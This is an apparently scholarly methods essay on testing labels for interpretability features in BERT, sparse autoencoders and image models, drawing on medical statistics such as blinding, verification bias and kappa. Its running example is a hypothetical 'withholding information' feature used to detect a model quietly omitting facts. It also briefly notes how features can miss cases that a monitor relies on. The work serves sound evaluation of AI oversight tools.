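Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used both kinds of control in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model from Google, and the version they studied represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They gave it about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They then made sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, or sentences drawn at random.

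Two annotators looked at each set and recorded any pattern shared by at least three sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

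The patterns in the top-activating sets were also stronger. On average, they covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. The annotators were clearly responding to real patterns in the text, but they found them just as often for random directions as for neurons.

The patterns also differed between collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one of the Wikipedia sets were about historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

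They trace much of this to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences form clusters, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. This resemblance doesn't mean that the direction represents what they have in common, and the sentences furthest along it in another collection will have something else in common.

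The annotators also contributed to the illusion by seeing patterns in random sets. In just over half of these sets, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern, and a single annotator would have seen one in about a third on average. Annotators varied widely in how many patterns they recorded, from 0.56 per set to 1.6 (a set could have more than one).

BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. In 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. The study also used so few sets that it could have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. And it examined whole-sentence representations in an old model, so the 82% is weak evidence of what random directions would score in a modern SAE study.

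This result undermines labels that have no control. Readers found a pattern nearly six times as often in the neuron sets as in the random sentences, which measure how often readers find patterns in ordinary text. A study with only that control would have looked like a success. Comparing the neuron sets with random directions tests whether the pattern depends on the particular feature, and here it did not. A researcher who labels a feature "withholding information" from its top passages needs to know how often an arbitrary direction in the same model would yield an equally neat label, such as "family secrets". Using text from more than one source would also help, since researchers should state when a label works only for news articles.

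### Random baselines for SAEs

Bricken and colleagues tried a different control, training an SAE on a copy of their language model with shuffled weights. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. This suggests that the richer features in the real model depend on what it learned and not just on the text. But the researchers knew which model they were looking at when they judged whether its features made sense, and that judgment should be made blind.

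In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions.

- **Frozen decoder:** the patterns that the SAE uses to rebuild the model's activity stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** these patterns can change during training but must stay fairly close to where they started.
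- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They scored the features with the explainer-and-scorer method of Paulo and colleagues. They used up to 15 top-activating passages to write each description and tested it on 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature. For one type of SAE, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, while guessing would score 0.5 on average.

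Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but the comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks from the two numbers alone. "Fairly close" means within about 37 degrees of the starting direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. More importantly, the encoder in this version trains freely, and the encoder determines when a feature fires, which is what the label describes. The frozen encoder is a much better match for BERT's random directions, and it did far worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The automatic score therefore distinguishes trained features from random ones but barely distinguishes them from partly trained ones.

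Their test with planted features is more worrying. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on it. In the more realistic of two settings, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

No blinded readers took part in this work. The team looked briefly at example passages themselves, focusing on the features with the best scores. A reader study could mix features from a trained SAE with features from a frozen-encoder SAE and show them all in the same format.

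### A blinded pilot with generated images

Removing names from the material doesn't guarantee blinding, as a study of image features illustrates. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of generating pictures that show what a feature responds to. MACO adjusts an image's pixels to activate the feature more strongly. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating pictures. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, steers an image generator directly towards pictures that activate the feature.

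For each of 100 features, raters saw four images from one method in a grid, without the method's name or the feature's number. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear the similarity was on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
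| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest score, which is encouraging for the method. But its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 points for the first rater to 2.55 for the third, who gave almost all of MACO's images the lowest mark. Zhou and colleagues note that methods like MACO often leave visible artifacts, which appear as fine, noisy texture. After a few grids, a rater could probably recognise MACO's images by this texture, even if the method weren't named.

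The scoring makes this worse, because the rubric gives the lowest mark to images that are "too unclear or uninformative". A method that produces cleaner pictures will score better even if the feature means nothing. The study doesn't describe using any meaningless items to measure this effect. An obvious control would be to steer the same image generator with random directions and mix the resulting pictures with the real ones. If the random pictures scored 2.5, the 2.9 that GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS would be much less impressive.

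### Readers who need context

Experts may reasonably object that blinding removes information they need. A feature's meaning can depend on which layer it comes from, which other features fire alongside it, or what the user asked earlier in the conversation. A reader who sees only isolated passages might miss the correct label "withholding information" because those passages don't contain the withheld fact.

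Researchers can meet this objection by collecting a blind answer before revealing the context. The FDA calls this sequential unblinding and recommends locking each answer before readers learn more.

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* to test whether radiologists reading prostate scans need the images taken after an injection of contrast dye. They recruited 62 readers from 20 countries and used scans from 400 men. For each scan, the reader first gave a verdict without the contrast images, then saw them and could update it. Readers knew the patient's age and blood test results throughout, but not the tissue sample results.

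The contrast images changed little. The patient's overall score stayed the same in 91% of the 6,174 readings. The share of significant cancers that readers caught rose from 88.6% to 89.4%, while the share of other patients they correctly cleared fell from 58.6% to 57.7%. In 206 readings, the contrast images led a reader to raise the score from intermediate to high, and 29% of these involved a significant cancer. The first set of answers was needed to separate what the contrast images added from what the readers already knew.

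Twilt and colleagues list the fixed order as a limitation. Readers who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would make the new information look less useful than it is. A second look can also improve an answer even without new information.

In a label study, readers could first describe in their own words what a feature's passages have in common and predict where it will fire on new ones. The researchers then lock these answers, reveal the proposed label and the technical context, and ask readers to answer again with fresh passages. Suppose most readers first write "bad news" but say the label "withholding information" fits perfectly once they see it. Their approval shows that the label is persuasive, but not that it is right. If their predictions also improve, that supports the case for giving readers context.

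For some features, the researchers could reveal a label that belongs to a different feature. Readers who accept the wrong labels as readily as the right ones are just agreeing with whatever label they are shown.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

The usual check in medicine is to ask people to guess which group they or their patients are in. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, propose a simple way to score the guesses. For two groups, A and B, their index is

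*p*(A) − *p*(B),

where *p*(A) is the share of guesses of "A" for members of group A, and *p*(B) is the share of guesses of "A" for members of group B. The index is 0 if the guesses don't depend on the true group and 1 if they are all correct.

Suppose a reader sees 50 features and 50 controls and guesses "feature" for 40 of the features and 38 of the controls. The index is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, so the blinding held, even though the reader called most items features. If the reader had guessed "feature" for only 15 of the controls, the index would be 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, which means the reader could often tell features from controls.

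Two older measures of blinding can mislead. The James index treats "I don't know" as the ideal answer. Its value is 0.5 both when everyone guesses at random and when half guess correctly and the other half say they don't know. The Bang index is calculated separately for each group and assumes that a blinded person is equally likely to guess either group. In an acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues reanalysed, 75% of the people who received real acupuncture and 80% of those who received a sham thought they had received real acupuncture. The Bang index values of 0.50 and −0.60 suggest that blinding failed in both groups, but the simple difference between the two proportions is −0.05.

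Petroff and colleagues also advise against allowing "I don't know", because its frequency depends on how staff ask the question. In their trial, 29% of patients at one site and 72% at another gave this answer.

Researchers should test blinding separately in each group that is supposed to be blind. *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz* reports Bang values for both the participants in a trial and the person who evaluated them. Converted to the simple difference, the values are about 0.01 for the participants, who could not tell real stimulation from sham, and 0.47 for the evaluator, who often could.

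Choosing when to ask for guesses is harder in a label study. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients to guess their treatment soon after they receive it, before its effects reveal the answer. Readers of feature examples can see a clear pattern immediately, and that pattern is itself a good reason to guess "feature". A high blinding index could therefore mean that the format revealed the source, or only that the features were more interpretable than the controls.

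To separate these explanations, researchers could show a second group of readers the same pages with every word replaced by a grey block, leaving only the layout and the shading of active tokens. If these readers can still pick out the features, the format reveals them and needs fixing before the main study. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, recommends describing how similar the compared treatments looked. A label study could show this similarity by publishing a few sample pages of features and controls. In the Anthropic study, a test with grey blocks could have shown whether the neurons on Jermyn's pages were recognisable from layout and shading alone.

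## Verification bias when only firing inputs are checked

Blinding helps protect readers' judgments from bias, but it doesn't correct for how the passages were chosen. If all the passages come from a feature's top-activating examples, readers can judge whether the concept is present when the feature fires, but not how often it is present when the feature doesn't fire.

The same problem affects evaluations of the blood test for prostate cancer. The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises with the disease, and the reference standard is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes small samples of tissue. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Few men below the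 threshold have one, so researchers have little information on how many of them have cancer. Researchers who calculate the test's sensitivity from biopsied men alone leave out most of the cancers the test missed, so they overestimate its sensitivity. This error, called verification bias, arises when the result of the test under evaluation affects which cases get checked.

Positive results can be verified far more often than negative ones. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a study in which 403 men had a PSA test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan. Doctors advised a biopsy for every man with at least one positive result, and 165 of these men had one. Of the 221 men with three negative results, one had a biopsy, because software had detected a suspicious area on his MRI scan.

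A researcher who labels a feature "withholding information" from its top 20 passages is selecting cases much as doctors do when they biopsy only men with a high PSA. Firing is the positive test result, reading a passage is the biopsy, and nobody reads the silent passages. The selection is narrower than in medicine, because most of the passages on which the feature fires weakly also go unread. What readers learn from the strongest passages may not hold for weaker ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on images that activated a unit less strongly.

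### Two meanings of "recall"

Reading a random sample of the passages on which a feature fires gives its positive predictive value, which machine learning researchers usually call "precision", while they call sensitivity "recall". But Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that human studies limited to the most strongly activating inputs measure only recall.

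The two usages differ in what they treat as the prediction. In the medical comparison, the feature is a test for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, so the firing is what is being detected and the two names are swapped.

| | Feature as a test for the concept | Label as a predictor of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firing inputs that contain the concept | Positive predictive value, or precision | Sensitivity, or recall |
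| Share of inputs with the concept on which the feature fires | Sensitivity, or recall | Positive predictive value, or precision |

Both usages are correct, and with either one, checking only firing inputs leaves the share in the bottom row unknown. "High recall" for a label in a paper could mean either share, so it is safer to write out in full which share is meant.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

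The usual remedy is a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. It works only if readers check some silent passages, but the proportion they check can differ between silent and firing passages.

The derivation starts from Bayes' theorem. Write F for "the feature fires", S for "the feature is silent" and C for "the passage contains the concept". Then

sensitivity = P(F | C) = P(F) × P(C | F) / [P(F) × P(C | F) + P(S) × P(C | S)].

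A computer can measure how often the feature fires across the whole collection, so P(F) and P(S) are known. Readers estimate P(C | F) from the firing passages they check and P(C | S) from the silent ones. This means scaling up the counts from each group of checked passages to the group's full size, then calculating sensitivity as usual.

Suppose the "withholding information" feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and readers check 200 of those and 1,000 of the rest.

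| | Feature fires | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the collection | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Passages checked | 200 | 1,000 |
| Checked passages with the concept | 180 (90%) | 10 (1%) |
| Estimated passages with the concept | 900 | 990 |

Among the checked passages, the feature fired on 180 of the 190 that contain withholding, for an apparent sensitivity of 95%. But the readers checked one in five of the passages where the feature fired and only one in 99 of those where it did not. Multiplying the 180 by 5 and the remaining 10 by 99 gives a sensitivity of 900/(900 + 990), or about 48%. The feature misses more than half of the passages that contain withholding, even though 90% of the passages on which it fires contain it.

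The estimate is also very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for 10 in 1,000 runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 475 to 1,800 missed passages in the whole collection. Sensitivity could then range from about 33% to 65%, before allowing for uncertainty about the firing passages.

The correction assumes that, among passages with the same test result, whether a passage is checked does not depend on whether it contains the concept. Statisticians call this "missing at random". In the study that Day and colleagues analysed, only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, and he had it because a scan looked suspicious. The correction used his result to represent 220 other men, so if his biopsy had found cancer, it would have assigned cancer to all 220. Day and colleagues therefore repeat the advice to verify a random share of people who test negative.

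Checking a random sample of negative cases is hard in medicine, because a biopsy can injure a healthy person. Reading a silent passage, one where the feature doesn't fire, injures nobody, so a label study can have a computer draw silent passages at random. Searching the silent passages for phrases such as "declined to comment" and treating the results as typical would violate the assumption that the checked passages are representative. The corrected sensitivity applies only to the collection that the passages came from. The BERT study found that the same neuron can show different patterns in different collections, so a sensitivity measured on news articles may be wrong for private conversations.

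### Too few missed cases

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can fail if readers find very few missed cases. Cronin and Vickers illustrate this with an invented study of 500 patients. Scans look abnormal in 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. Scans look normal in the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find five cancers. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. After correction, they are 57% and 91%, respectively.

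But the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on those five cancers. Cronin and Vickers changed their number and left everything else alone.

| Cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each of these cancers stands for ten patients, because doctors took biopsies from only a tenth of the people with normal scans. Finding one cancer instead of two, which could easily happen by chance, raises the estimate by ten points.

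Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom were ill. They measured the test's accuracy by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher test result than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the test's true AUC was 0.75. They varied how many people had their diagnosis checked and how strongly the chance of being checked depended on the test result, applied the correction, and repeated each simulation 2,000 times.

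| Share of people checked | Which people | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | How often a 95% interval contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.73–0.77 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly those with high results | 0.58–0.86 | 77% |
| 30% | Mostly those with high results | 0.68–0.81 | 89% |
| 60% | Mostly those with high results | 0.71–0.79 | 93% |
| 10% | Spread fairly evenly | 0.68–0.82 | 93% |
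| 60% | Almost nobody from the lowest 40% of results | 0.55–0.82 | 67% |

The corrected values were close to 0.75 on average in most of these simulations, so the correction removes most of the bias, but the estimate from any single study can be far from the true value. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a study of 5,000 people with 10% checked, mostly those with high results, is about as precise as a study of 100 people with everyone checked. Checking more people doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Checking 10% of people fairly evenly gave better estimates than checking 60% and leaving out nearly everyone with a low result.

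The confidence intervals in the table come from bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the existing data and repeats the calculation on each. If the data contain no missed cases, the new samples will not either, so every one will give a sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers found an example in a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% based on 435 women, 122 of whom had the reference examination. One missed case would have reduced this to 70%. The estimate from a heart study with 32 missed cases was much more stable, at 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

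Feature studies are especially prone to this problem because most features are silent on nearly all text. If the readers in the withholding example had checked 100 silent passages instead of 1,000, there would have been a 37% chance that none of them contained the concept. The corrected sensitivity would have been 100% if no passages contained it, 48% if one did, and 31% if two did.

Automatic scoring often uses few silent examples, which are passages where the feature doesn't fire. EleutherAI's version of the explainer-and-scorer method includes 20 random silent examples in each feature's test material. If 1% of silent passages contain the concept, there is an 82% chance that all 20 lack it. Twenty examples are enough to expose a label so broad that it fits almost anything, but they can't show whether the feature fails to fire on half the passages that contain a rare concept.

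Readers' mistakes also distort the results far more on silent passages than on firing ones. If a feature never misses a case of withholding, but readers wrongly see withholding in 1% of the passages that lack it, they would report about ten cases in 1,000 silent passages, and the corrected sensitivity would be about 48% instead of 100%. A second, independent reader could catch many of these false alarms. But if the second reader saw only the passages that the first marked as positive, this would introduce verification bias again, because nobody would recheck the cases that the first reader overlooked.

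### Feature sensitivity

Researchers can look for missed cases by having a language model write new passages and checking whether the feature fires on them, rather than by searching ordinary text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) do this without a label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collect 15 short passages on which it fires, ten from the top of the activation range and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They give these to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

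If a feature doesn't activate on passages written from the label "withholding information", either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. Writing passages directly from the examples, without the label, tests only the feature. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

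The method was applied to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. These features would pass a test based on top-activating examples.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations, so the team ran a blinded check with human readers. Each of 102 items showed several passages that activated a feature, plus one extra passage. The readers rated how closely the extra passage resembled the others, without knowing which of three kinds it was.

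| Further passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real passage that activates the feature | 24 | 83% rated "indistinguishable" |
| New passage that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% rated "indistinguishable" |
| Passage written for a different feature | 16 | All rated "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The study is small, and at least one author was a rater. But hiding the categories from the raters and including two kinds of control make it more convincing than most human evaluations of features. The raters could clearly recognise a passage that didn't belong, yet they saw almost no difference between passages on which the feature fired and those on which it did not.

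Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, and Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, fails to fire on text about algebra because a narrower algebra feature fires instead. This may not harm the SAE's reconstruction, but it is a serious problem for anyone who monitors only the general feature.

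These averages probably make SAEs as a whole look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. The remaining features fire more often and are probably simpler, and a feature for withholding might well need more context than the test allowed.

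Their score also measures something narrower than the sensitivity that the Begg and Greenes correction estimates. A high score shows that a feature responds reliably to text like its examples, but the feature's sensitivity depends on how much wider its label is than those examples. If the "withholding information" feature fires only on press officers who refuse to comment, the new passages will also be about press officers, and the feature could score 100% while missing every patient who hides a diagnosis and every company that hides a defect.

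### A crowd study beyond top activations

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for neurons in image models against the whole range of inputs, using raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raters saw a label and 15 photographs, and selected the photographs that contained the concept it named. The researchers compared these answers with the neuron's measured activations.

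Their measure is the correlation coefficient between the neuron's activation on each image and the presence of the concept in that image, from 0 to 1. Both values are standardized by subtracting their average over all images and dividing by their standard deviation. The correlation is the average product of the two standardized values. It is 1 if activation rises exactly linearly with the concept and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

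Correlation falls both when the neuron fires without the concept and when the concept appears without the neuron firing. In the withholding example, if we count the feature simply as firing or silent, the correlation is about 0.65. It would have been about 0.92 if sensitivity had really been 95%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, an earlier paper by members of the same group, found that scores on many common measures don't change even after massive changes to the concept labels, but correlation passes its tests.

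At $0.004 per rating, having three people rate all 50,000 images in the collection would cost $600 per label. A small random sample would cost less, but it may contain no images with a rare concept. The researchers therefore used importance sampling to favour informative images. An image that is 40 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample then counts one fortieth as much.

The most informative images contribute most to the correlation, typically because the neuron fires strongly and the concept is present. Nobody knows in advance which images contain the concept, so the team guessed using SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They drew 80% of the images according to these guesses and 20% at random. This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

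### Pooling unreliable ratings

In a validation study with ten neurons, nine raters judged each of 600 images per neuron, and about 23% of their answers disagreed with the ImageNet labels. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in ImageNet rather than mistakes by the raters.

When a concept is rare, an error rate like this can produce far more false positives than true positives. If 50 of 50,000 images contain an ibex and every rater is wrong 23% of the time, one rater would correctly mark about 38 ibexes and wrongly mark almost 11,500 other images. A majority vote among three raters would reduce the false positives but still leave thousands.

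Oikarinen and colleagues instead used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the concept is present. If the error rate is *e* and *y* out of *m* raters answer yes, then

- the probability of these answers when the concept is present is proportional to (1 − *e*)^*y* × *e*^(*m* − *y*);
- the probability when it is absent is proportional to *e*^*y* × (1 − *e*)^(*m* − *y*).

The calculation also needs a prior, which is the probability, before anyone looks at the image, that the concept is present. The researchers used either 5% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for each one. The results below are for three raters, an error rate of 23%, and some illustrative priors.

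| Ratings | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 4% | 66% | 97% |
| Two yes, one no | 0.3% | 15% | 77% |

A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in all six cases. The Bayesian calculation requires more evidence for rare concepts, and it cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image. If most people mistake an ibex for a goat, three matching answers are much weaker evidence than the formula implies. The team also tried letting the error rate vary between images, but this performed slightly worse, perhaps because there were too few ratings to estimate it.

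Importance sampling and Bayesian pooling together made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. On the validation neurons, estimates from 180 images with three raters per image differed from the correlation calculated from the ImageNet labels by about 25% on average with the 5% prior and about 20% with SigLIP's prior.

### Which labelling methods won

The main study compared five ways of writing labels for 100 random neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. It covered 1,000 labels in total and cost $2,160.

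- **Linear Explanations** describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, fitted to its whole range of activations. The study limited it to one concept per neuron.
- **CLIP-Dissect** finds concepts with the help of CLIP, another model that matches images with text.
- **INVERT** chooses among the class labels that came with the images, again limited to one per neuron.
- **Describe-and-Dissect** has language models describe the most strongly activating images.
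- **MAIA** is a language model agent that can inspect strongly activating images and create or edit others to test its ideas.

The average correlations were as follows.

| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 5% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
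| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations. They attribute the weaker results of MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect to inconsistent quality and to overly specific labels written from the strongest activations. This fits with an earlier paper by Oikarinen and Weng, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which found that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect and that inputs with lower activations are often very different from those with the highest. Members of the group developed three of the five methods, including Linear Explanations.

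The scores are generally low, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no single concept can describe such a neuron well. One neuron in ResNet-50, for example, fires on both trains and invertebrates. Raters' mistakes also reduce the correlations. But a few neurons in ViT-B-16 scored above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on ibexes and mountain goats. SAE features might score higher because they more often respond to one thing, but the study didn't include any.

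### Changes since the first version

The figures changed considerably between the two versions of the paper.

| | Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the validation study | 5 | 10 |
| Raters' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | 30 times | 13 times |
| Saving from pooling | 5 times | 3 times |
| Combined saving | 150 times | 40 times |
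| Images and raters per label | 90 images, 2 raters | 180 images, 3 raters |
| Cost of the main study | $720 | $2,160 |

The first version deliberately used five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", which probably partly explains its lower error rate. In the later version, the average correlations also fell for all five methods, although Linear Explanations still ranked first and CLIP-Dissect second. The idea therefore held up in a harder test, but the later figures are better for planning a study, because an error rate measured on such clear concepts would be a poor guide to how often people misjudge withholding.

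### The risks of a model's help

This study used SigLIP to compute the concept scores from which Linear Explanations generated its labels, to help choose the five methods for the human study, to select the images that raters saw, and to provide one of the priors. If SigLIP is wrong about a concept, the same error could affect each of these steps.

Selecting the images is the safer of the model's two roles in the human evaluation. Because the researchers know each image's chance of selection, they can correct for SigLIP's preferences. And because 20% of the draws are random, every image has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random sampling, so no image can count more than five times as much as it would in a random sample. Using a poor model therefore mostly wastes money. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, SigLIP's guidance reduced the average error from 68% to 9%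 for concepts it could detect almost perfectly. For concepts it could barely detect, the error was 27% with or without guidance.

Rare mistakes could still go unnoticed. If a language model selects passages for a study of withholding but counts only open refusals as withholding, it will give a low score to an answer that leaves out one of five defects without saying so. Such answers would reach readers only through the random draws, which might include one or two of them or none. The estimate would be right on average over many studies but could be badly wrong in this one, as in the simulations by Cronin and Vickers.

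Using the model's estimate as a prior is riskier, because no weighting removes its effect. In the first version of the study, SigLIP's prior could be as low as 0.1%. With the later error rate, three raters who all saw the concept would raise this to only 4%, so the prior would outweigh their agreement. This would matter for quiet omissions, because raters might recognise them and the prior would cancel their answers.

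The prior also affected the comparison between methods, increasing the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B-16 from less than 0.01 to about 0.09. With the 5% prior, that lead was not statistically significant on either model, although Linear Explanations beat the other three methods significantly on both. MAIA rose from last place to third on ViT-B-16 when SigLIP supplied the prior. The human ratings alone therefore support a weaker conclusion than the headline result.

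There are still good arguments for using the prior. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label, more than the 540 their budget allowed. By that standard, the columns with the 5% prior are noisier and may hide real differences. Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 gave similar results, though the two models probably make some of the same errors. The team also tested whether labels could help find neurons that detect new categories of image. Linear Explanations did best on all three collections, but on one its AUC was 0.727, against 0.726 for CLIP-Dissect.

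These arguments depend on how reliably the model recognises the concept. The validation study used ImageNet classes, which have official labels and SigLIP recognises well. Withholding has no comparable labels, so a study would also need to establish how reliably a model recognises it. Researchers could still use a model to select passages, provided they choose a substantial share at random and record each passage's chance of selection. They should then calculate the result using the same prior for every passage, and separately report any version that incorporates the model's output.

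## Agreement among human and model readers

Every correction for verification bias relies on the readers' answers. The easiest check on those answers is to have two readers judge the same passages independently and measure how often they agree. But readers can agree because they make the same mistake. Two readers who both treat any bad news as "withholding information" will agree on nearly every passage and be wrong about many. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if one reader finds the concept in a passage and the other doesn't, either one of them is wrong or the definition is unclear for that passage.

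### Kappa

Readers sometimes agree by luck, especially when both say "no" to almost everything. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two readers, subtracts this luck:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the share of passages on which the readers agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree if each said "yes" at their usual rate but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

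Suppose two readers judge 100 passages for a rare concept and another 100 for a common one.

| | Rare concept | Common concept |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 1 | 47 |
| Only reader A says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only reader B says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Both say no | 94 | 48 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 93% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 |

For the rare concept, reader A says yes to 4% of the passages and reader B to 3%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.1% of passages and both would say no to 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.1%, so *c* is 0.932. Kappa is then (0.950 − 0.932)/(1 − 0.932) = 0.26. This low value is appropriate because only one of the six passages marked by either reader was marked by both. Raw agreement is almost uninformative for a concept as rare as withholding, so a study should publish all four counts.

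The effect also appears in real data. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists made 146 paired assessments of breast tissue. They agreed on whether the tissue contained a tumour in 97.3% of assessments, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement on whether the specimen was suitable for reading was higher, at 98.6%, but kappa was only 0.65, presumably because nearly every specimen was suitable.

Kappa depends on the mix of passages as well as on the readers. Researchers can raise it just by adding passages that contain a rare concept, so two kappas are comparable only if the mixes are similar.

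Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for ratings on a scale. A weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. The most common version uses squared differences:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the readers' ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Suppose two readers use each point of a five-point scale equally often, give identical ratings to 60% of features and differ by one point on the other 40%. Ordinary kappa is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.50. The average squared difference is 0.4, compared with 4 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.90. A paper that reports kappa should therefore state which version it used.

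Studies of features often report a correlation instead. Correlation shows whether readers rank features similarly, but it ignores any constant difference between their scores. If one reader always scores a feature one point higher than the other does, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

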